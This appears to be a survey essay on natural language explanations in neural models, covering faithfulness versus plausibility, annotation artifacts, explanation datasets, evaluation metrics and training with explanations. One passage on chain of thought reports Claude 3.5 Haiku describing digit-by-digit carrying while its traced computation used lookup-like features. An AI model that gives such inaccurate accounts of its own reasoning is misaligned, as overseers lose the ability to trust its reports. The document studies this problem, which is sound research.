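# Natural Language Explanations in Neural Models: Learning From Them, Producing Them and Judging Their Quality

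## What a natural language explanation is and what it should do

A natural language explanation, which some papers call a free-text rationale, is ordinary text that gives a reason for a model's answer. It can state what led the model to the answer or why the answer is right. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, mentions a dataset that pairs a self-driving car's decisions with sentences about them, for instance that the car changes lanes because a school bus ahead is stopping. A passenger may take that sentence as a report on how the car's software made the decision, but it may only give a sensible reason for changing lanes in that situation.

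People want such explanations because neural networks are hard to interpret. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to move the output closer to the desired one. Programmers don't write the resulting rules, so they can't look them up. A decision tree is easier to interpret because every node is a rule, as Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) point out in their survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. At each layer, it turns the text into long vectors of numbers, called activations.

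Developers can train or prompt a language model to produce explanations. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for one job, such as questions with both answers and explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of worked examples in the prompt for the model to follow, without changing its parameters. Early studies covered in the survey by Lyu and colleagues found that a few examples were enough for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write fairly plausible explanations. Another study found that such explanations often had no basis in the input or did not support the answer they accompanied.

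### Highlights, free text and chain of thought

Much of the early work used a task called natural language inference. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. Suppose a model reads the premise "a man plays guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "a man is asleep", and correctly picks contradiction.

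A highlight explanation marks the input words that mattered most to the answer. Formally, it is a list of scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$, one for each input word. One way to compute a score is to mask the word and measure how much the model's output changes. Here the highlights might fall on "plays", "guitar" and "asleep", and the reader has to work out what connects them. A free-text explanation can state the connection, as in "Someone playing guitar on a stage is awake", which draws on knowledge that appears in neither sentence. Camburu collected about 570,000 human-written explanations of this kind in the e-SNLI dataset.

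Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is $\sqrt{25 + 144} = 13$, adds up the three sides, and answers 30. Researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers on multi-step problems, as Sun (2026) notes in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Many now also read the text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, from April 2024 to June 2025, by how much they relied on it as an explanation. By this estimate, 217 of them made a central claim that depended on the text reflecting what the model actually computed.

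### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the explanation. A model that answers first and explains afterwards works in two steps:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y).$$

Nothing in $z$ can have contributed to $y$, because $y$ was produced first. The explanation may still be true, as a person's account after the fact may be, but the setup doesn't guarantee it. Lyu and colleagues observe that if the explaining part learns from human-written explanations, training pushes it only towards text that people find convincing.

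The opposite order puts the explanation first and, in its strict form, hides the input from the part of the system that answers:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid z).$$

The explanation is now, in a sense, the reason for the answer, but this does not show *how* the system used it. Explanations for natural language inference tend to follow templates. "X is a type of Y" usually goes with entailment, and "X is not the same as Y" with contradiction. The answering part could therefore rely on the template and not the content. Many systems also loosen the second step to $p(y \mid x, z)$, so the answering part receives the original input too and can answer without using the explanation.

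A single model can also produce the explanation $z$ and the answer $y$ together, $(z, y) \sim p(z, y \mid x)$. This distribution factors as both $p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$ and $p(y \mid x)\,p(z \mid x, y)$, so the formula alone does not show whether the answer depends on the explanation or the explanation on the answer. In a language model, the order of writing partly determines this, since each word can depend only on the words before it. Chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, but it does not have to, because the model still has access to the input and may already have been likely to give a particular answer before it wrote any reasoning.

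### Four properties, and a case where they come apart

An explanation is correct if its content is true and supports the answer. It is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to the answer. It is useful if it helps a given reader, human or machine, do a given task better. Papers use these terms inconsistently. "Fidelity" often means faithfulness, "persuasiveness" often means plausibility, and many papers never make clear which property they measure.

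Now suppose the model labelled the guitarist pair a contradiction because of the single word "asleep", which occurs mostly in contradictions in its training data. This is close to a real case. SNLI, an influential training set for the task, came from crowd workers who read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Captions tend to show people doing things, and an easy way to contradict them is to put the person to sleep, as Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues noticed in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They measured how strongly a word $w$ gives away a label $l$ with a simple ratio:

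$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

In a third of the SNLI training data, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that "asleep" occurred 523 times, 83% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. Since the three labels are about equally common, a word that carried no information about the label would occur in contradictions around 33% of the time.

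Such patterns are usually called annotation artifacts, after *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), and a model can use them to label many items correctly without the premise. Poliak and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone, and it got 69% of the test items right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The problem was worse when language models replaced the crowd workers. When Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the workers' instructions, classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96%.

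The explanation "a guitarist on stage is awake" is correct and plausible but unfaithful, because the model's answer did not depend on the guitar. "The word 'asleep' signals contradiction" is faithful, but it does not justify the answer, because the word would still be there if the premise were about a man in bed, and the label would then be wrong.

Which explanation is more useful depends on what the reader is trying to do. The remark about the guitarist is more useful for judging whether this answer is right, because the reader can check it against the premise, but the remark about the word is more useful for predicting the model's next answer. If the premise became "a man lies in bed, snoring" and the hypothesis stayed the same, a reader who took the guitarist explanation at face value would expect entailment, while a reader who knew about the word would correctly expect "contradiction"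 again. The changed premise is an example of a counterfactual input, an altered version of an input used to test whether the model's answer changes with it.

Something similar happens in large language models. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that do addition with features that work like a lookup table for sums such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That is a correct way to add, and few readers would doubt the explanation, but it leaves out the lookup.

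### Faithfulness on its own terms, and by degree

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the standard case for judging faithfulness separately from plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge weighs reasons that played no part in the prediction and has no cue to be suspicious, so it does more harm than an unconvincing explanation would. Lyu and colleagues show that an explanation can have one property without the other. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but incomprehensible, and an explanation that copied the user's own reasons would be perfectly plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

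Several rules for testing follow. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human raters should not score faithfulness, because a person who already knew the model's reasons would not need the explanation. Nor should a test depend on the correct answers to the task, since the model's wrong answers have causes too. They also rule out user performance as evidence of faithfulness, and support this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking word highlights and make better decisions, even though all the system's claims about what the model relied on are false.

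Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is much smaller than the process behind the answer, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some inputs. Under a yes-or-no standard, every method would therefore count as unfaithful, because anyone who looked for a counterexample would find one. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. In the guitarist example, if the model had used both the word "asleep" and the conflict with the premise, "a guitarist is awake" would be partly faithful because it would give only part of the model's reasons.

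If faithfulness is a matter of degree, someone has to decide how much is enough, and there is no agreed answer. The disagreement is sharpest over omissions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that plant a cue in the prompt and count an explanation as unfaithful if it fails to mention the cue. They argue that a short text has to compress a computation spread across a whole network, so a missing factor may mean that the explanation is incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not put every internal step into words, but they require it to disclose all the critical causes. They also want each step to make a difference to the answer and the answer to depend on the steps. Their fourth requirement is that the reasoning be sound, but they concede that a faithful account of bad reasoning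 will be unsound, so soundness fits better under correctness. The remaining dispute is over which causes count as critical. This is easy to settle in the guitarist example, because the omitted word alone determined the output.

### Why the model's reasons are hard to establish

Anyone with full access to a model can inspect every parameter and activation, but these contain no reasons in words, and finding information in them does not show that the model used it. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and number of words even when these were irrelevant to the task. Sun concludes that because nobody can observe the decision process directly, every test of faithfulness measures a proxy for it, and different proxies can give different results.

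Even complete knowledge of a model's rules may not single out one true explanation of its output. Camburu shows this with a toy program that scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. On "The movie was good, it was actually nice" the program returns 0.7. One explanation is that only "nice" mattered, since the program stopped before checking for "good". But without "nice", the program would still have returned 0.6 because of "good". The Shapley value, a method from game theory, accounts for this by averaging how much each word adds to the score over every order in which the words could be added. "Nice" adds 0.7 if it comes before "good" and 0.1 if it comes after, an average of 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after "nice", an average of 0.3.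 Both explanations are accurate, but only the second counts "good" as a reason for the score.

Researchers get around the problem by making assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three behind the tests then in use, and the survey by Lyu and colleagues gives counterexamples to each. The first is that two models with the same outputs must reason in the same way, but different sorting algorithms produce identical lists through different steps. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, but a model may recognise one cat by its body and a nearly identical one by its ears. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently. In "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", masking either "mediocre" or "bad" leaves the review negative, so masking one word at a time may suggest that neither mattered.

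Training faces the same obstacle. Annotators can write down why "contradiction" is the right label for the guitarist, and a model can learn to imitate them, but they cannot write down why the model chose that label. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that supervision for faithfulness cannot be obtained. This seems right for human annotators, but experiments on the model can still yield facts about it that do not depend on anyone's sense of what sounds reasonable. For example, if we replace the guitarist with a man in bed and the answer stays "contradiction", we learn one such fact, though only about that one change.

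## Collecting human explanations and scoring text against them

In most datasets of human explanations, people are shown a label and explain why it is right. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 such datasets and finds three uses for them. Researchers add explanations to the training data to improve a model's performance on the task itself (with mixed results), train models to write explanations, and score models' explanations by comparing them with human ones. Bad data matters most for scoring, because a bad reference makes a good machine explanation look bad, while a model may still learn something from a noisy explanation.

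### Three datasets

To build e-SNLI, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) recruited 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label from SNLI, and had to explain why the label was correct. They first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of those words with the same spelling. The sentence also had to contain other words, since an explanation should state how the highlighted words are connected. For a contradiction, workers had to highlight words in both the premise and the hypothesis. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, which kept them from confusing it with the premise. An entailment explanation had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already state, while one good reason was enough for the other labels. The instructions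 favoured sentences that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" over "It cannot be inferred they are women."

The web form rejected explanations under three words and any copy of the premise or hypothesis. Many workers got past it with sentences like "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fit any neutral pair and explain nothing. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, flagged every explanation within a few character edits of one, and collected new explanations for the flagged 11% (roughly 60,000 pairs). They also graded 1,000 random examples by hand, giving $k/n$ credit to an explanation that included $k$ of the $n$ required reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment, where workers often stopped after one reason.

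Even after this cleaning, most explanations followed one of 28 templates tied to a label, so an explanation tends to give away its label. A classifier that saw only the explanation got 96.83% of the labels right. Wiegreffe and Marasović don't regard the templates as a defect in themselves, because "a dog is an animal" is how people explain why a sentence about a dog entails one about an animal.

CoS-E is noisier. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected it in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Workers again highlighted words and then wrote a short explanation, but with fewer rules, and only one worker explained each question. Wiegreffe and Marasović list poor explanations left in the larger version, which has 10,962 explanations in total. "Rivers flow trough valleys"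 appears 529 times, "health complications" 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the dataset. For a question about what a little girl thinks boys have, the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed", which looks like text pasted from a description of the 2014 film *Cooties*.

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, collected new explanations for the same questions in a dataset named ECQA. They wanted each explanation to contain all the knowledge needed for the answer, show why each wrong option is wrong, leave out anything redundant, and read as connected prose. Annotators at a private firm wrote separate facts supporting the right option and opposing the others, then combined them into a paragraph. For a question about where a frisbee in play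 is likely to be, CoS-E has "A frisbee floats on air." ECQA adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, and ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA explanations average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 in CoS-E. Three judges compared the two datasets on 100 questions and preferred ECQA overall 92% of the time.

ECQA does not always meet its own standard. Judges found the facts supporting the right answer fully satisfactory in 83% of samples, but the facts against the wrong answers fully satisfactory in only 67%. One of the facts against a wrong answer is "Skydive is an irrelevant answer." Sometimes the question is at fault. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) reproduces a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The official answer is "meow", and the ECQA explanation adds that a cat cannot see the king.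 The explanation does not rule out sleeping all day or shedding fur, both of which cats do.

Collecting better explanations takes more labour. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite VCR, a dataset of about 290,000 explanations for questions about images, as an example of good quality control. Its workers had to pass an exam, and the lead author reviewed their work every 48 hours. More generally, Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend having a second group of workers edit the first group's explanations. They also recommend asking workers whether they agree with the label, because someone who has to defend a label they think is wrong can only guess at the reason.

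### Counting shared words

The cheapest way to score a machine's explanation is to count the words it shares with a human one. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, looks at runs of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the machine's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, $c$ the length of the machine's text and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

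The first factor penalises text shorter than the reference. ROUGE, a family of metrics from text summarisation, also measures how much of the reference the machine's text covers. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Researchers often report it as an F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

Take the guitarist again, with "Someone playing guitar on a stage is awake" as the reference for why he is not asleep.

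| Machine's explanation | Correct? | ROUGE-1 (F1) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sleeping man cannot perform music | Yes | 0.14 | 0 |
| Someone playing guitar on a stage is asleep | No | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The correct explanation shares only the word "a" with the reference. The wrong explanation differs from the reference in one word, so its four precisions are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. Their product is 1/2, and its fourth root is 0.84.

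Real systems make the same kind of mistake. For a pair about firefighters leaving a subway station, one of the e-SNLI models wrote that "firemen are putting out of a subway station", where "coming out" would have made the explanation right. Camburu and colleagues gave it a zero. Each test item had three human explanations, so they also computed BLEU for one person's explanation against the other two. The table shows that score alongside the scores of their three models, with their own correctness grades for the first 100 test items. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, and the human figure for correctness comes from the separate sample of 1,000.

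| Who wrote the explanation | BLEU | Correct, graded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model that picks the label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model that explains first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Model that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |
| Another human annotator | 22.51 | about 90% |

BLEU ranked the three models in the right order, but it scored the human explanations about the same as the worst model's, even though the human explanations were correct far more often. BLEU measures shared words, so it penalizes explanations that agree the guitarist is awake but say so in different words.

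CoS-E shows the same gap. The explanations from Rajani and colleagues' model scored a BLEU of only 4.1 against the human ones. Yet when people had to guess the answer from an explanation without seeing the question, they chose the intended answer 42% of the time with the model's explanations and 52% with the human ones.

Measures that compare meaning do better than those that count overlapping words. Aggarwal and colleagues had an annotator restate 100 commonsense facts and write 100 others that differed in meaning from the originals, then tested which measures could distinguish the two groups. ROUGE correlated with the human labels at 0.22 and a measure built on a neural language model at 0.60. They had already dropped BLEU, which did worst in an earlier test. But even a perfect measure of meaning could only show whether the machine gave the same reason as the reference, and there may be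 several good reasons. The reference may also be worse than the machine's explanation. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* found that crowd workers often preferred GPT-3's explanations to crowd-written ones.

Many researchers therefore grade explanations by hand. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI usually sample 50 to 100 explanations and compare them with the human ones. With 100 items, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a sample of that size can distinguish a poor system from a decent one but can't rank two similar systems.

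### What a single number hides

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) call all such automatic measures proxy scores because they stand in for the benefit to a user. They first object that few researchers check whether the scores match users' opinions. The few studies that did found weak correlations. For free-text explanations of answers about images, the best of ten measures correlated with human ratings at 0.29. In a study of explanations of a statistical model, the best of eleven reached 0.39, while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82.

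Schuff and colleagues ran their own study on HotpotQA, where a system answers a question from ten Wikipedia articles and selects the sentences that support its answer. These explanations aren't free text, but they are scored in much the same way. Seventy-five crowd workers rated ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5. The official score also seemed to lose validity over time, as its correlation with the ratings fell from moderate to slightly negative across successive twelve-month windows. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. That is plausible, but the ten systems were spread over about three years, so each window contained only a handful.

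Schuff and colleagues also object that one score mixes several qualities. The official HotpotQA score multiplies the quality of the answer by the quality of the selected sentences, so a system can raise it without explaining anything better. When they sorted all the scores and ratings into groups whose members rise and fall together, the automatic scores for answers fell in the same group as people's ratings of answer correctness, but the official score was not grouped with any of the human ratings.

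Finally, they criticize leaderboards that rank systems by a single score, because the winner depends on which score is used. One system ranked fourth among the real systems on the official score but last on a measure of how well its explanation and answer fit together. The human-annotated explanations, which top the official ranking by construction, ranked in the middle when users rated usability. These explanations scored slightly below a version that returned every sentence of all ten articles, though small differences mean little with five raters per system.

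As an alternative, Schuff and colleagues propose ranking systems by Pareto fronts. A system belongs to the first front if no other system scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This avoids having to weigh clarity against correctness, but it separates systems poorly. On the human ratings, eight of the fifteen systems shared first place, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the right supporting sentences.

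### Language models as judges

A language model can read an explanation and grade it without a reference, at a fraction of the cost of a person. This is a recent practice for explanations: in early 2025, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) still found little work on it. The usual check is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

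where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is stricter than correlation, since a judge who always scores one point too low correlates perfectly with people and never agrees with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 models as judges in general rather than of explanations, found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, at a kappa of 0.80.

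How well model judges agree with people about explanations depends on what they are assessing. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The models agreed well with people on whether an explanation gave the cause and what to do about it, but poorly on whether it was brief enough, which the people also disagreed about among themselves. The models were also more unanimous than the people, so agreement among several model judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

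Expert material is harder for models to judge. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models and a legal expert judged whether passages from European Court of Human Rights cases supported the predicted outcome. Kappa was at best between 0.2 and 0.4, and this estimate is uncertain because there were only 30 documents. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), models judged explanations of circuits, the parts of a neural network that together carry out some task. Their kappa with human annotators was 0.48 on whether the explainer had a sound plan for testing its explanation. The humans also agreed less with each other on this question, and the researchers dropped it as an official score.

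Model judges also have biases unrelated to quality. In work on chatbot answers, they have tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text that resembles their own. ECQA-style explanations are seven times as long as CoS-E ones, so a preference for length could easily be mistaken for a preference for completeness.

### Why none of this measures faithfulness

With good references or careful judges, these scores can show whether an explanation is correct and whether people find it plausible. Correctness is worth measuring partly because it is hard to fake. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on SNLI hypotheses without their premises, one to predict labels and the other to write explanations. On the same 100 test items, the first predicted 66 labels correctly, but the second wrote only about 7 correct explanations. A system that regularly writes correct explanations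 must therefore be using the premise.

This does not show that the premise decided the *label*. Camburu and colleagues suggested that when their explain-first model gets a label right, we can be more confident that it does so for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, objected that a model trained to explain the correct label has to determine the label before writing the explanation. The classifier can then infer the label from the explanation's template. They concluded that researchers have to test faithfulness separately from the accuracy of labels and explanations.

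Schuff and colleagues make a more general argument. If we keep an explanation but replace the system behind it with one that reaches the same answer in a different way, the explanation remains equally plausible but may no longer be faithful. Every score in this section is a function $s(x, y, z, r)$ of the input, the answer, the explanation and perhaps a human reference $r$, but not of the model. Suppose one classifier labels the guitarist pair by comparing the two sentences and another by spotting the word "asleep". If both come with the explanation "a guitarist on stage is awake", they get the same score from BLEU, from a crowd worker and from a language model.

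## How models learn from explanations

A label marks the guitarist pair as a contradiction, and an explanation adds the reason. One would expect a model to learn more from both than from labels alone, but the inputs it receives after training come without human-written explanations. Training methods handle this differently depending on whether the model takes explanations as input or generates them.

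### Reading an explanation along with the input

In the simplest method, the model receives the explanation $z$ together with the input $x$ and learns to predict the label $y$ from both:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Such a model needs an explanation for every new input too. That is workable if a person is already giving the system feedback, but not if the system has to run by itself. An explanation of a test item can also give away the answer, a problem called label leakage. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, warn that researchers may then mistake the work of a human labeller for an improvement in the model.

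Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, used this method to score human explanations by how much they help a model. They fine-tuned two language models, T5 and BART, with and without explanations in the input. Let $A_{a \to b}$ be the accuracy of a model that trains on format $a$ and takes the test in format $b$, with $z$ for inputs that include explanations and $\varnothing$ for inputs that don't. Their score is

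$$\text{TREU} = (A_{z \to z} - A_{\varnothing \to \varnothing}) + (A_{\varnothing \to z} - A_{\varnothing \to \varnothing}).$$

These are the results for T5, in percent except for the last column. The first bracket shows the gain for a model trained with explanations, and the second shows the gain for a model given explanations only at test time. ComVE is a dataset for identifying which of two sentences goes against common sense.

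| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations in the test only | Explanations in training and test | TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2 | 74.6 | 98.9 | 0.591 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 80.3 | 0.197 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7 | 67.6 | 98.1 | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 88.0 | 52.7 | 94.9 | −0.284 |

BART gave the same ranking. Yao and colleagues conclude that even the noisy CoS-E explanations help models, and that ECQA's are the best of the five. But label leakage could also explain both results. ECQA explanations give reasons for the right option, so a model can score 98.9% by picking the option that the text supports, without knowing anything about the subject of the question.

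The score also depends on how well the model does without explanations. In the first bracket, the model gained 7.4 of a possible 9.3 points on e-SNLI and 18.3 of a possible 30.5 on CoS-E v1.0. The e-SNLI explanations therefore removed a larger share of errors than the CoS-E ones, but they rank lower because the second bracket makes their score negative. Models trained without explanations lost more than 40 points on neutral pairs when the test included explanations. Yao and colleagues suspect that negations in sentences like "not all babies are blonde" caused the drop.

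Models trained with explanations did worse than ordinary models when Yao and colleagues took the explanations away. Extra training data hardly helped. The researchers infer that the models had learned to rely on explanations instead of learning the knowledge in them.

### Writing an explanation as a second target

A model can instead learn to write the explanation as well as the label. Training then minimises a sum of two losses:

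$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_\theta(z \mid x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. The hope is that parameters which are good for explaining are also good for answering. At test time the model needs only $x$, so leakage can't inflate its accuracy. It can make the second target pointless, though. If an explanation does little more than restate the label in a template, learning to write it adds little to learning the label.

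Free-text explanations have worked poorly as training targets. Hase and Bansal list four earlier studies that used them this way, and none improved task accuracy. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers. Yao and colleagues found that T5's accuracy fell when it had to write the explanation along with the label, from 69.5% to 64.6% on CoS-E v1.0 and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA.

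Highlighted words have worked better. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, trained a student model to predict the outputs of a teacher, which could be a person or another model. The student saw explanations during training but never in the test. If $f_T$ is the teacher and $f_S$ the student, their measure of the student's success is

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \text{the share of new inputs on which } f_S(x) = f_T(x),$$

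and the value of a set of explanations is the rise in $A$ when the student trains with them. Since every student faces the test without explanations, one that has merely learned to read labels off them gains nothing.

Pruthi and colleagues passed the highlights to the student in two ways. One was the two-part loss above, with equal weights. The other acts on the student's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each word. It adds a penalty

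$$\lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{expl}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}})$$

to the loss, where $\alpha_{\text{expl}}$ spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted words and KL measures how far the student's attention departs from it. With 600 film reviews that people had highlighted, the attention penalty raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while the two-part loss made no real difference (75.2%). With 1,200 reviews the figures were 81.1% without highlights, 84.0% with the penalty and 82.5% with the two-part loss.

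To check that explanations couldn't help students merely by leaking the label, Pruthi and colleagues constructed some that highlight the first tenth of a review if the teacher's output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. These reveal the label perfectly but carry no other information about the review. They would get a perfect score in a test that showed students the explanations at test time. Here students saw them only in training, and the accuracy of a student with 1,000 reviews and the attention penalty fell from 91.5% to 82.8%. Highlights taken from the teacher's attention raised it to 93.9%. One small student, a network without attention, is a partial exception. With 4,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.4% on the label-revealing highlights and to 75.8% on random ones, so some of the gain seems to come from having any second task. The gain almost disappeared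 with 8,000 reviews.

Hase and Bansal describe a penalty like this one as a way of using explanations as a prior, meaning that it pushes training towards some models over others before the labels have determined which fits best. This requires a rule for turning an explanation into a preference among models. For highlights, a simple rule is to prefer models that rely on the highlighted words. It is much harder to say what a sentence such as "someone playing guitar on a stage is awake" implies about a network's parameters.

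### Using an explanation on the way to the answer

The explanation can also be a middle step that the system supplies for itself. In principle the system weighs every possible explanation by how well it suits the input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

In practice, the model generates one or a few explanations and answers from those, so no person has to write any at test time. Leakage can cause problems during training if the answering part $p(y \mid x, z)$ learns from human explanations that give their labels away. It then learns to rely entirely on the explanation, which at test time comes from a model that may have predicted the wrong label. According to Hase and Bansal, such systems had not produced lasting improvements in accuracy by 2021.

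Hase and Bansal preferred to look explanations up. For a new input, their system retrieves explanations that people wrote for *other* examples in the training set, with

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(f(z)^\top f(x)\right),$$

where $f$ turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar vectors get a high probability. The sum then runs over only the best few. They never let the system retrieve an example's own explanation, even in training, which blocks the leak and keeps training similar to the test.

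They first tried this on an invented counting task, where they could control what the explanations contained. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one particular integer occurs more often than another. The first integer is an index that stands for two candidate pairs, and the second is a 1 or a 2 that selects the pair to count. In their example, the index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and a 1 selects the first pair. The label is 1 because the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. The explanation is the list (962, 80, 40, 17, 27).

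The training set had 500 indexes, with ten sequences for each. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got about 62% of the labels right after training on these 5,000 sequences without explanations, and 87% after training on 50,000. With 5,000 sequences and retrieved explanations, it got more than 98% right.

Hase and Bansal varied the task and found six conditions for explanations to help. An explanation has to supply something the model can't easily work out from the input. When there were only a few indexes, each with hundreds of examples, RoBERTa learned what to count without help. Some simple feature also has to link a new input to the right explanations. When they removed the index from the sequences, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, close to chance. An explanation of one example also has to be relevant to others. When the test used new indexes, retrieval helped by 7.6 points if similar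 indexes stood for similar pairs, and by 4.3 points if the pairing was random. Two further conditions concern training. The part that retrieves and the part that answers each have to be fairly good before the other can learn from it, and training both from the start failed.

The remaining condition is that the model can interpret the explanation. Hase and Bansal shortened the explanations to the two integers that mattered, which a person would find clearer, but accuracy stayed at around 75%, the score a model gets if it mixes up the two pairs and answers 1 whenever either pair indicates 1. RoBERTa processed the explanation as two more numbers at the end of a list of numbers. Even the full explanations failed when both pairs gave the same answer throughout training, because the labels then gave the model no reason to prefer the right pair. This weakens the case for using explanations to steer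 a model away from a shortcut like the word "asleep", which is one of their most natural uses.

Hase and Bansal found no statistically significant gain from retrieval on three real datasets. These were e-SNLI and two datasets, TACRED and SemEval, in which the model names the relation between two marked phrases. The largest gain was 0.63 points. With all of e-SNLI, accuracy rose from 91.06% to 91.41%. Doubling the number of labelled TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.28 points without any explanations. Hase and Bansal could not determine which condition had failed. For e-SNLI, relevance is a likely candidate, since "not all babies are blonde" explains one pair but is little help with others. TACRED had only 169 explanations for about 68,000 examples.

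Hase and Bansal expected that larger models would need fewer explanations because they would know more, but would also be better at interpreting the explanations they were given.

### Explanations in a few-shot prompt

In few-shot prompting, each of the $k$ worked examples can come with its explanation:

$$p(y \mid x_1, z_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, z_k, y_k, x).$$

Someone has to write only $k$ explanations, which can be reused for every new input. Leakage is harmless here because even if $z_1$ reveals $y_1$, $y_1$ is already in the prompt, and $z_1$ does not contain the answer to the new question.

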